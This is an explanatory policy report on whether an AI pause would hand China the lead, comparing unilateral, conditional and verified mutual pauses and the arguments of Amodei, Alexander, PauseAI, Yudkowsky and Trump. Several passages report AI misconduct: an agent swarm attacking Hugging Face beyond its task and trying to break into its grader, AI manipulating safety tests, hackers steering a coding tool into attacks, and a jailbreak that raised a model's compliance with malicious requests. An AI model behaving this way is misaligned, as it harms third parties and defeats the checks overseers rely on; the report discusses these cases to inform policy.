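# The lose-to-China objection to an AI pause: one-sided pauses and verified mutual pauses

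## The objection and the kinds of pause it could apply to

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to building AI models more capable than the current frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The halt may last for a fixed time or until some condition is met, and people can keep using existing models. A common objection, which this report calls the lead objection, is that if America pauses and China doesn't, China will take the lead in a technology that could decide economic and military power.

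American politicians often raise this objection. In September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, citing Reuters).

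Most advocates answer that they never proposed stopping alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* includes a reply from the campaign group PauseAI, which says it mainly wants a treaty that China would also have to sign. The exchange is familiar enough that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote it up as a comic dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* records that David Manheim, after taking part in a 2023 online debate on pausing, concluded that many opponents were attacking something other than what supporters had in mind. Some campaigners, however, do want developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended them against Alexander's criticism.

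### Why anyone wants a pause

Advocates of a pause fear above all that people will lose control of AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for taking that fear more seriously than before. The first is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could advance AI faster than anyone can understand the results. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although the attack had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet.

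Advocates want a pause to give safety work time to catch up. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly says that developing methods to control AI is limited more by time than by chips, energy or money. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that period. He now believes an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

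His own proposal is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Trump still raised the lead objection to it. The objection logically applies, because it works against any one-sided slowdown, and a full stop is only the extreme case.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the lead objection has four premises:

1. The pause binds us.
2. It does not bind the rival.
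3. The rival uses the time to catch up or pass us.
4. That outcome is worse than the risk the pause reduces.

The objection is that we should not pause because a rival would keep going and gain on us. "We" usually means the United States and the rival is usually China, but the same reasoning applies to a cautious company and its competitors. *Pause For Thought* gives both versions and calls the problem "burning timeline in a race". If America pauses and China does not, America ends the pause where it started, but China has caught up. If compliance is loose, the companies that care most about safety obey while the others pull ahead.

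The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who rejects one of them may still oppose a pause for another reason, such as that it would delay new medicines.

Premise 4 is a comparison that people who raise the objection often leave unstated. Two different beliefs can support it. The first, which is political, is that an authoritarian state that gets powerful AI first will use it to dominate everyone else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has this partly in mind when he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". The second is that a one-sided pause would not reduce the danger, because less careful developers elsewhere would build the same systems. Nora Belrose, whose case against pausing *Pause For Thought* quotes at length, expected the countries outside a pause to care less about safety than those inside it.

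The two beliefs call for different replies. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everybody, whoever builds it, has little reason to fear a Chinese lead more than the AI itself. That person still has to answer Belrose, because a pause that only moves the work elsewhere would save nobody. But many supporters of a slowdown worry about other risks. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites the poll and lists job losses, inequality and the electricity use of data centres among the reasons people might want to slow down. A voter worried about jobs has to weigh a Chinese lead against unemployment, which is a much closer comparison than one against extinction.

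### Compute and the present lead

Whether premise 3 is true depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the rival starts. *Pause For Thought* illustrates this with a "surgical pause". If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years, spend the time on safety, and still build it first. But, as the essay concedes, nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to be built or how large the lead is.

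Much of the lead rests on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the quality of a large model depends primarily on how much compute was used to train it, and methods developed in one country soon reach the other. Governments can also count chips and restrict their sale far more easily than they can police ideas. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a working pause would involve monitoring advanced chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that stayed out. Such an export ban bears directly on premise 3, because a rival with fewer chips gains less from each month of someone else's pause.

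Belrose, however, described ways a one-sided pause might speed up the rival as well as stopping the leader. Developers in a country that had paused could train models remotely on hardware in one that had not. The less cautious researchers could work remotely for foreign labs, and governments outside the pause would see an opportunity and invest heavily.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a useful measure of the current lead. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the strongest are Chinese. The paper takes an open-weight model's score on a composite index of tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model did as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score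 93 days earlier, a gap of about three months.

The gap had been 64 days on 4 November, when Kimi's weights came out, and it grew only because no stronger open model appeared after that. The measure leaves out unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private, in which case the real American lead could be longer. It could also be shorter, if a Chinese company has a better model that it has not published. The figure measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and does not predict how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

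The best-known request for a pause, a 2023 open letter, asked AI companies to stop for six months. If only American companies did that now, and Chinese developers advanced at the leaders' recent pace, a three-month American lead would disappear about halfway through the pause.

### How a mutual pause meets the argument

In a multilateral pause, several countries, including the United States and China, pause together. If the pause works as designed, premise 2 is false because the rival stops too. A critic who describes China racing ahead while America sits still is objecting to a one-sided pause. To apply the lead objection to a multilateral pause, the critic has to argue that premise 2 would still be true, which could happen in three ways.

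China might refuse to pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether America would consider pausing if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know and wondered aloud whether China would pause too. If a treaty takes effect only once China has signed, China's refusal means that America isn't bound either, so premise 1 fails and neither country falls behind. Refusal brings the objection back only if America stops anyway, for example because a campaign for a joint pause has built enough support at home to pass the American half by itself.

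China might instead sign an agreement and then secretly train new models. AI Frontiers calls the general problem the assurance dilemma: even when a deal would benefit both sides, neither can be sure that the other will keep its word. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that holding back is rational for a country only if it is confident that its rival is doing the same. She adds that Beijing has the same problem, since it would have every reason to defect if it believed American labs were advancing in secret.

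The deal might also hold for a while and then collapse. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers who started again could make a sudden jump on better hardware, an effect that *Pause For Thought* calls compute overhang. The larger jump would probably go to whichever country had built up more chips in the meantime, which might not be the one that was ahead when the pause began.

Each of these routes needs its own evidence, whether about Chinese politics, detection, or how agreements end. Competition between the two countries does not establish any of them on its own.

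### Who stops

Proposals for a pause differ in who stops, on what condition, and who checks compliance. In a unilateral pause, a single country or company stops regardless of what its rivals do. For example, Congress could ban the training of larger models for a year, however fast Chinese labs moved. Premises 1 and 2 would both be true of such a ban. In a multilateral pause, Washington and Beijing could, for example, agree to each ban training runs above a certain size.

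A partial pause falls between a one-sided pause and a verified mutual one. It binds some countries, companies or kinds of work but not others. For example, American and European companies might stop while the rest of the world continued, or a law might ban only AI research that AI systems conduct without supervision. The lose-to-China objection applies to whatever the pause leaves free, so its strength depends on how much that is. A pause by America and China would also be partial if a third country with enough chips did not join.

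Amodei's pacing plan covers the same range in three steps. The first, which Anthropic took alone, is to give outside evaluators lasting access to a company's work. The second would coordinate companies within democratic countries, and the third would try to bring in authoritarian governments.

### On what condition

The 2023 open letter, for example, unconditionally requested an immediate six-month pause. Manheim preferred a pause that would end once governments had set up an agency to examine new frontier models, rather than after a fixed period.

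A conditional pause, such as the one Wagman proposes, is a commitment to stop only if a specified condition is met. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research on its own, increasingly skilled attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual surge in chip use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, specified development work would slow or stop before anyone reached that capability. Until then, neither country would have to limit its work.

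A pause can also be conditional on what the rival does. In a reciprocal pause, America might stop only for as long as Chinese labs do. This is easy to confuse with stopping alone, because one side may have to stop first. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan in which one leading company halts its work on capabilities, invites others to follow, and resumes training if they do not. Irving calls this a unilateral pause, but it is conditional because its continuation depends on what rivals do. The lead objection therefore has to be about the period before the company resumes training.

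### Who checks

Some pauses would rest only on a promise, as when a company announces that it has stopped training and asks the public to believe it. Embedded evaluators, the outside staff in Amodei's first step, would improve on this because they could see whether a company was keeping its commitments. Wagman cautions that they could check only the company where they were placed. They would not tell Beijing whether another American laboratory had secretly kept training, or tell Washington anything about China.

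A verified pause is a multilateral pause in which each side can check that the others are complying. According to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), verification is meant to let countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work on site beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them about their work and examine the hardware by hand. Wagman does not expect any such system to be perfect. She proposes that cheating should be likely enough to be detected, and the consequences serious enough, that each government decides it is better off keeping the agreement.

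## The case that America should not slow down

The most detailed accounts of what America would lose if China led in AI come from Anthropic, whose chief executive now wants the industry to slow down. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), the company's head of national security urged a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 to keep advanced chips out of China. Anthropic's paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the same case at greater length, comparing a future in which America is one to two years ahead with one in which China has almost caught up.

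The two documents target distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and gaps in American export controls. Neither argues against a pause or a treaty. But they give reasons to think that a Chinese lead would be very bad, and the fourth premise of the lead objection depends on that claim.

### What a Chinese lead would mean

The military argument is about who gets a new capability first. Anthropic expects that once a model can do something like coordinate a drone swarm, the government that controls it could deploy that ability within weeks, so even a lead of a few months would matter. The company's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have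 used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

Chhabra gave the senators a reason to think that even a tie in AI would favour China. China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large. With equally good AI, China might therefore be better placed to mobilise for a war. He also described a September 2025 spying campaign in which Chinese state hackers manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into attacking about thirty organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The episode shows how useful AI already is to attackers, but it is poor evidence for the value of an American lead. The hackers used an American model, and a lead protects a country only if its companies can control who uses their models.

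On political freedom, Anthropic notes that dictatorships have always needed people to watch, censor and arrest others, which limits how much they can repress. Powerful AI could remove that limit. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring, and China's sale of similar systems to other governments.

Anthropic also thinks that whichever political system produces the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use everywhere, and it doubts that Chinese developers would set careful ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. American government testers found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.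 These figures support Belrose's worry that a one-sided pause would hand the work to less careful developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with the labs whose access to chips and models it wants to restrict.

### Why a lost lead might stay lost

In most industries, a country that falls behind can catch up later. Anthropic thinks AI may be different because an advantage in compute compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better training methods, which let it get more out of each chip. Once AI models do much of the research, the best models also help build their successors. They could also speed up research in semiconductors and biotechnology, which would extend a lead in AI to other technologies.

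This argument is a stronger objection to a one-sided pause than the simple claim that a rival would use the time to catch up. The paused country would stop this cycle while its rival's kept running. If the rival drew ahead just as AI was taking over AI research, it might keep improving faster even after the pause ended, widening the gap.

But the cycle favours the country with more compute, which is America. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. After a short pause, American companies would restart with far more chips than their Chinese rivals. A lasting Chinese lead is therefore most plausible if the pause is long, or if China obtains many more American chips during the pause. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing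 contest.

### President Trump's replies

Trump does think the AI race has a finish line. His statements of September 2026 were much broader than Anthropic's, and he made them in response to actual calls for a slowdown. On 14 September, after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked for more government oversight, he posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes the post alongside one from Altman, who had said the companies needed the government's help with international coordination. Trump also argued that restrictions on American companies would benefit only Chinese ones, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax," says a "high IQ" president* (2026).

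These posts are aimed at regulation and slowdown in general. Trump did not distinguish between a plan that binds only America and one that also binds China, although Amodei had proposed bringing in authoritarian governments and Altman had asked for help to do something similar. Trump's complaint does apply to the first two steps of Amodei's plan, which would leave Chinese labs free to continue.

Eight days later, Trump addressed the United Nations General Assembly. The leaders of more than twenty countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither America nor China had signed (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. He also claimed that whoever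 masters it first wins (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026).

The proposal Trump rejected here was multilateral, so the fear of losing the lead to China can't be his whole reason for rejecting it, since a scheme that bound China would not give China the lead. He also gave as reasons his hostility to global control as such and his belief that the warnings are a hoax, as he believes climate change warnings are. If a pause prevents no harm, it isn't worth any sacrifice, whether or not China pauses too.

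He also told the assembly that America was "leading now over China by a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). If that is true, it weakens his case, because a country with a large lead can slow down for a while and still be ahead. The objection is stronger on estimates of a smaller lead, such as Raschka's finding that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind.

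### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent

Most critics of a pause argue against one version of it, but the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (August 2026) argues against two separately. The first is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building new AI computing capacity in the United States and ban related exports. The Free Beacon calls this unilateral disarmament by a country that is already under cyberattack. It argues that the bill would let foreign companies overtake American ones when America should be using better AI to find and fix its own weaknesses.

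This is the lead objection in its plain form, and it fits a ban that applies only in America. Calling such a ban "disarmament" overstates its effect, since it would stop new construction but leave existing data centres running. The export ban would also deny rivals some of the chips they need to catch up. Still, American defenders' AI would improve more slowly, while attackers elsewhere would face no such limit.

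The second proposal came from the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who wants an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, which came into force in 1970, the five recognised nuclear states kept their weapons and the other members promised not to build any. The Washington Free Beacon replies that the treaty failed, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since its ratification.

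That count is hard to judge without some idea of what would have happened otherwise. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine, so nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people feared in the early 1960s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had a weapon before it came into force. North Korea is the only country that joined, left and then tested a bomb.

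The comparison does not show that the treaty was the cause. Kennedy gave his warning while he was seeking a ban on nuclear tests, and he may have been too pessimistic. The Free Beacon argues instead that most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them. It notes that Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and that South Koreans and some Japanese politicians are now reconsidering for the same reason. The two explanations are compatible, because an ally that relies on American protection may still want a treaty that lets inspectors check on its neighbours.

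If countries such as South Korea went without nuclear weapons mainly because America protected them, however, the precedent is less encouraging for an AI pause. America can't offer China similar protection in return for giving up advanced AI. A pause between America and China would be more like the limits that Washington and Moscow negotiated on their own nuclear arsenals, where each side held back because the other did.

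The nuclear record is also a low standard for an AI agreement. The world has survived four additional nuclear states, each of which took years to build its weapons. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, as the strongest supporters of a pause believe, one successful violation might be enough to cause it, and an agreement as effective as the Non-Proliferation Treaty could still fail at its main purpose. This argument, which the Free Beacon does not make, is better than counting the four states.

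It does argue that a treaty would come too late, because hackers can already download models that help them break into computers. Chinese hackers used one against Taiwanese government websites. This is a good reason to doubt Mallaby's hope that negotiators could stop existing hacking tools from spreading. But it has little to do with a pause on building more capable models, since countries could keep using the models they have for defence.

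### How much safety would cost in the race

Some advocates of AI safety accept that it matters a lot who builds powerful AI first. In Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, Scott Alexander agreed that the more powerful AI becomes, the more important it is for free countries to have it before dictatorships do. But he argued that the safety laws under discussion would cost too little to change who gets it first.

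Alexander started from the estimate that America had ten times as much compute as China, which he took to be a lead of one to two years. The laws mostly required companies to publish safety policies and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train, or roughly a thousandth of the training cost. People who worked at AI companies told him that staffing and delays would raise this to about 1%, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of laws. By his estimate, the total of 2% would mean that an American company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could train one 9.8 times larger.

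If a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, and equal percentage increases in compute add equal amounts of time, a 2% loss of compute shortens the lead by three to six days. The argument does not extend to a one-sided pause, because stopping for a year would use up between half and all of the lead that Alexander described. He did not claim otherwise, and said that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one.

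He also compared the effect of safety laws on America's lead with the effect of selling chips to China. He cited projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and about 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If the government allowed sales of advanced chips, the ratio could fall to about two. Yet David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the export controls. This is a fair complaint about the priorities of some people who raise the lead objection, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic, which wants the controls tightened.

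In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the writer Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2% was far too low, because rules slow down everyone who has to work around them. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and Krishnan believes they hold the company back by much more than that. He doesn't measure how much more, and he concedes that the lawyers also prevent expensive mistakes. Alexander's 1% already included an allowance for delay, but that allowance was a guess. Neither has data on how much a safety law slows an AI company.

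Krishnan's other main criticism was that Alexander relied on an unstable assumption about China's plans. Alexander thought Beijing was content to stay a year or two behind on models and to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots sooner. Krishnan pointed out that the head of DeepSeek already believed in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the Chinese government has often moved large amounts of money quickly when it saw a strategic opportunity.

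Krishnan argues that how much a delay would hurt America depends on whether AI will soon improve itself and on how close the race is. If both countries are near that point and nearly level, every month matters. If America has a durable advantage, it could perhaps accept being six months slower. Since he wrote, the situation has moved towards the first case. Amodei says that AI now does much of the work of building its successors, and the measured gap between the best public models is only a few months. That makes a one-sided slowdown more harmful to America, though the speed of self-improvement is also one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down.

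Krishnan also questioned how bad it would be to come second. If AI turns out to be a very useful but ordinary technology, he wrote, losing would leave America in roughly Europe's position, which is "not that bad". But if AI becomes something like a god, the loss would be permanent. This reply may suit voters who mainly worry about jobs, but it has limited use for those who most want a pause, because they expect godlike AI.

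Even the claim that losing is forever is open to doubt. A reader commenting on Krishnan's post pointed out that the first country whose AI improves itself may not be the one whose AI improves fastest. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability every four weeks, and a rival starts twelve weeks later from the same level but doubles every three weeks. The rival catches up 48 weeks after the leader began. The commenter allowed for an exception: the leader might use its temporary advantage to buy up the world's chips or sabotage its competitors. That exception covers much of what worries the critics, because they partly fear what China would do with a lead.

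### Which versions apply to a mutual pause

If Chinese labs also paused, most of the dangers Anthropic describes would no longer be reasons against a pause. No Chinese lab would reach a new military capability first, and China could not use the pause to start the self-reinforcing cycle of AI research. The Free Beacon's charge of disarmament and Trump's claim that only China would benefit also depend on Chinese companies being able to continue.

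China could gain ground even during a pause that both countries kept. In a footnote, Alexander observes that America is concentrating on building models while China is still learning to make advanced chips. A treaty that stopped work on models and left chipmaking alone would therefore hold back America's main effort but not China's. Alexander suggests limiting Chinese chip development too, compensating America in some other way, or delaying the treaty five to ten years until China's chips have caught up. A delay would be little use to anyone who thinks the danger is close. Alexander expects China to be able to compete seriously on compute by about 2035, so this objection is much stronger against a ten-year pause than a six-month one.

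China's industrial strength raises a similar problem. During a pause, both countries could keep using their existing models, and the advantage might shift to whichever was better at applying them. Alexander and Chhabra both think China is strong at this, especially in manufacturing. A fair agreement might have to cover some military uses of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Other objections would remain even if a pause bound both countries equally. China's participation would not satisfy Trump, who considers the danger a hoax and international control unacceptable. It would only partly satisfy the Free Beacon, which doubts that a treaty can restrain a government that wants to break it.

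## What pause proposals ask for

Most of the harms that critics describe would follow only from a pause that left China free to continue, and Scott Alexander thinks almost nobody has proposed one. In his March 2026 dialogue on pausing, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter explains that America should negotiate with China so that both countries stop together. The opponent replies that China will race ahead while America pauses, and gives the same reply when the supporter explains again.

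The supporter then suggests some better objections. China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, or the world might lose too many of AI's benefits. The supporter takes these seriously and has at least a partial answer to each. The two governments could work out a framework now and use it later if a frightening accident made them more willing. They could agree in advance on a red line that would start the pause and on the safety measures that would end it. Each could monitor the other's data centres.

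The opponent ignores all of this, and the supporter loses patience and says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" The supporter adds that anyone who disagrees has a responsibility to name someone who does want one, and promises to criticise that person as hard as the opponent does.

Alexander quotes three sources as evidence. PauseAI writes in its *FAQ* that it is "primarily asking for an international pause". In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that the reader's own country should stop alone and fall behind. They want enough major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, so that no country loses out by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, described a sequence of agreements between companies, then America and China, then everyone else.

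All three want other countries to stop too, so the quotations are good evidence of their goals. But the lead objection is mostly about what America should do if China refuses, and someone who wants the whole world to stop can also think America should stop first. The passage from the book addresses this by making each country's decision depend on the others' willingness. PauseAI's sentence doesn't address it, because an organisation can ask "primarily" for an international pause and still ask for a national one in the meantime.

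### The 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and its letter has more than 31,000 signatures.

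The phrase "all key actors" shows that the signatories did not want one company or country to stop while the rest carried on. But the letter contains no treaty, names no country, and does not specify who would check that the labs had stopped. It does mention independent outside experts, but they would audit the safety rules that the labs wrote during the pause.

The institute seems to have been thinking more of scientists restraining themselves than of governments negotiating over weapons. The letter's examples of technologies that society had already paused include human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes and research that makes viruses more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, cites as its precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant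 DNA worked out rules for resuming them.

The proposed moratorium would let the US government stop an American company that ignored the letter, but not a company in China. The letter does not address whether the US should impose a moratorium if China would not. Nobody had to decide this, because no leading lab stopped and no government imposed a moratorium.

The FAQ addresses the worry that other countries would catch up. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building an AI that might be uncontrollable. It did not say that China would have to stop as well. In the first reply, it allowed that a rival might continue but denied that the rival would gain enough to matter. That was reasonable when very few developers could train a model like GPT-4, but it is a poor answer now that Raschka puts the best Chinese open-weight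 model only about three months behind.

Even in 2023, the answer did not fit well with the rest of the plan. The letter asked for *at least* six months, and the FAQ conceded that setting up the new institutions would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The assurance about catching up would not have covered a pause long enough to finish that work, and a six-month pause would have ended before most of it was done.

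Another difficulty is that the letter's threshold would have shrunk OpenAI's lead even if every lab in the world had complied. A developer whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training bigger models until it reached that level, while OpenAI could not have trained anything more powerful. Still, nobody could have overtaken OpenAI without breaking the pause. This is a real drawback of a mutual pause for critics who want America to stay well ahead, but those who only fear China taking the lead have much less reason to object.

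How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on where negotiators set the threshold. The best American and Chinese models are now both far beyond GPT-4, so a treaty that used the 2023 threshold today would stop both countries from training anything better than what they already have. The gap between their models would stay roughly the same. A threshold at the level of the best American model would let China close the gap.

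### Yudkowsky's worldwide shutdown

A week after the open letter, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in the *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a shutdown of the large computer clusters that train the most powerful models. He considered exempting AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped that exemption if it complicated matters.

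He wanted a worldwide ban but allowed that it might start in America. In that case, he wrote, China would need to see that America was "not seeking an advantage". He did not say how long America should wait for China to follow, or whether it should lift the ban if China never did. To deal with countries that stayed out, he wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre with an air strike.

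Yudkowsky rejects the last premise of the lead objection. He described advanced AI as a technology that "can have no true owner" and expected it to kill everyone in both America and China. This argument will persuade only people who share his estimate of the danger, and most politicians who raise the objection don't share it.

The 2025 book is much clearer that a country should not stop alone. Its website has a draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with detailed terms for countries that refuse to join. Only members could own advanced AI chips or run large AI projects, and they would need international supervision where the work might otherwise lead to superintelligence. Countries outside the treaty would get no access to the chips. Members could also take "Protective Actions" to stop a dangerous project elsewhere, though the draft includes a dispute-settlement procedure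 that should make such actions rarer.

These terms are much harsher on non-members than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not bar countries that never joined from building a bomb. According to the notes to the draft, even one such exception would be a grave danger with superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a separate draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Its governing council would at first consist of only America and China and would need both to agree, so an agreement of that kind can't begin with America alone.

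### PauseAI's proposal

Alexander cites PauseAI first, but its proposal contains the best evidence critics have against him. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI asks for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) then writes, "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." It singles out the United States, or California specifically, because almost all the leading AI companies are there.

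According to the next paragraph, however, countries and companies cannot be expected to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for a long time unless others do the same, and "this is why we need a global Pause". The proposal then describes a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign and a new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs. The agency could track chips, monitor electricity use, inspect data centres and encourage whistleblowers. The February 2025 version still contained both the call to individual countries and the argument for a global pause (PauseAI, 2025).

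Alexander's challenge has an answer, at least for those two versions. The first organisation he quotes had told America to stop immediately, without making this conditional on China.

The two statements are consistent if the national pause is short and reciprocal, so that America stops, presses for a treaty and resumes if no other country joins. But neither version includes a time limit or a plan for resuming. PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong* stresses that the group's proposed pause is of indeterminate length, in contrast to the six months in the Future of Life Institute's letter. If China refused to join, an American government that had followed the proposal would have to decide for itself whether to resume.

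The proposal calls for a global pause on the grounds that a national one won't last, because countries will not give up an advantage for long. A person could believe this and still want any willing country to pause. But on its page about what might go wrong, PauseAI also warns that a national pause could do harm. It writes that if one country pauses, others will continue, and a less cooperative one may be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. It lists such a pause among outcomes that might be worse than no pause at all.

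PauseAI, a leading campaign for a pause, makes the lose-to-China objection itself. This is hard to reconcile with its call for individual countries to act now. As a remedy, PauseAI suggests that campaigners be consistent and clear about what they want, but its own proposal was not.

The February 2025 version added a plan for reaching a treaty faster. PauseAI called the involvement of America and China "crucial", but it also wanted a process that no single country could veto. These aims are in tension. If China's involvement is essential, China can block the treaty by staying out. If the treaty can go ahead without China, it could bind America but not Chinese labs, and the lead objection would apply even though dozens of countries had signed.

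PauseAI proposes, in general terms, responding to a country that breaks the treaty with economic sanctions, and with military intervention as a last resort. Sanctions might be enough against a small country with a few thousand imported chips. China has its own chipmakers, a very large economy and nuclear weapons, so the threat would be less effective and much more dangerous to carry out.

Published extracts from the April 2026 version repeat the argument for a global pause with one small change. PauseAI (2026) now writes that it does "not expect" countries to pause for long by themselves. The extracts omit the earlier call for individual countries to act, but it is unclear whether the group has dropped it. They add a safeguard for countries worried about what happens after a pause. Even if someone learned to build a safe superhuman AI, a large enough coalition of countries could veto its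 use, including the instructions and values its developers gave it. This responds to the fear that whoever builds such a system first will use it to dominate everyone else, and it would reassure China and America equally about each other.

PauseAI's other statements in 2026 put more weight on an international agreement. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, agree with people inside the race that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer". They want a treaty with verification and a permanent body to enforce it, and they think this will require enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's main goal is a global pause under an international agency. Da Rui and Fournes note that PauseAI US, which campaigns in Washington, is a separate organisation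 with different leaders and a different approach, so it may not share their position.

Even the newer wording leaves some room for one country to go first. Calling unilateral pausing no *long-term* answer does not rule it out as a short-term one. PauseAI Global (2026) also calls for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place" in its charter of March 2026. Such a pause would begin before the standards existed and end once they did, but the definition does not specify whether everybody would have to stop at the same time.

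In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI writes that it does not expect any single country or AI company to stop, and it also proposes a "unilateral supply-chain pause" as an alternative to a treaty. Nearly all the chips that train large models depend on three companies: Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that TSMC uses. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole AI industry would have to pause.

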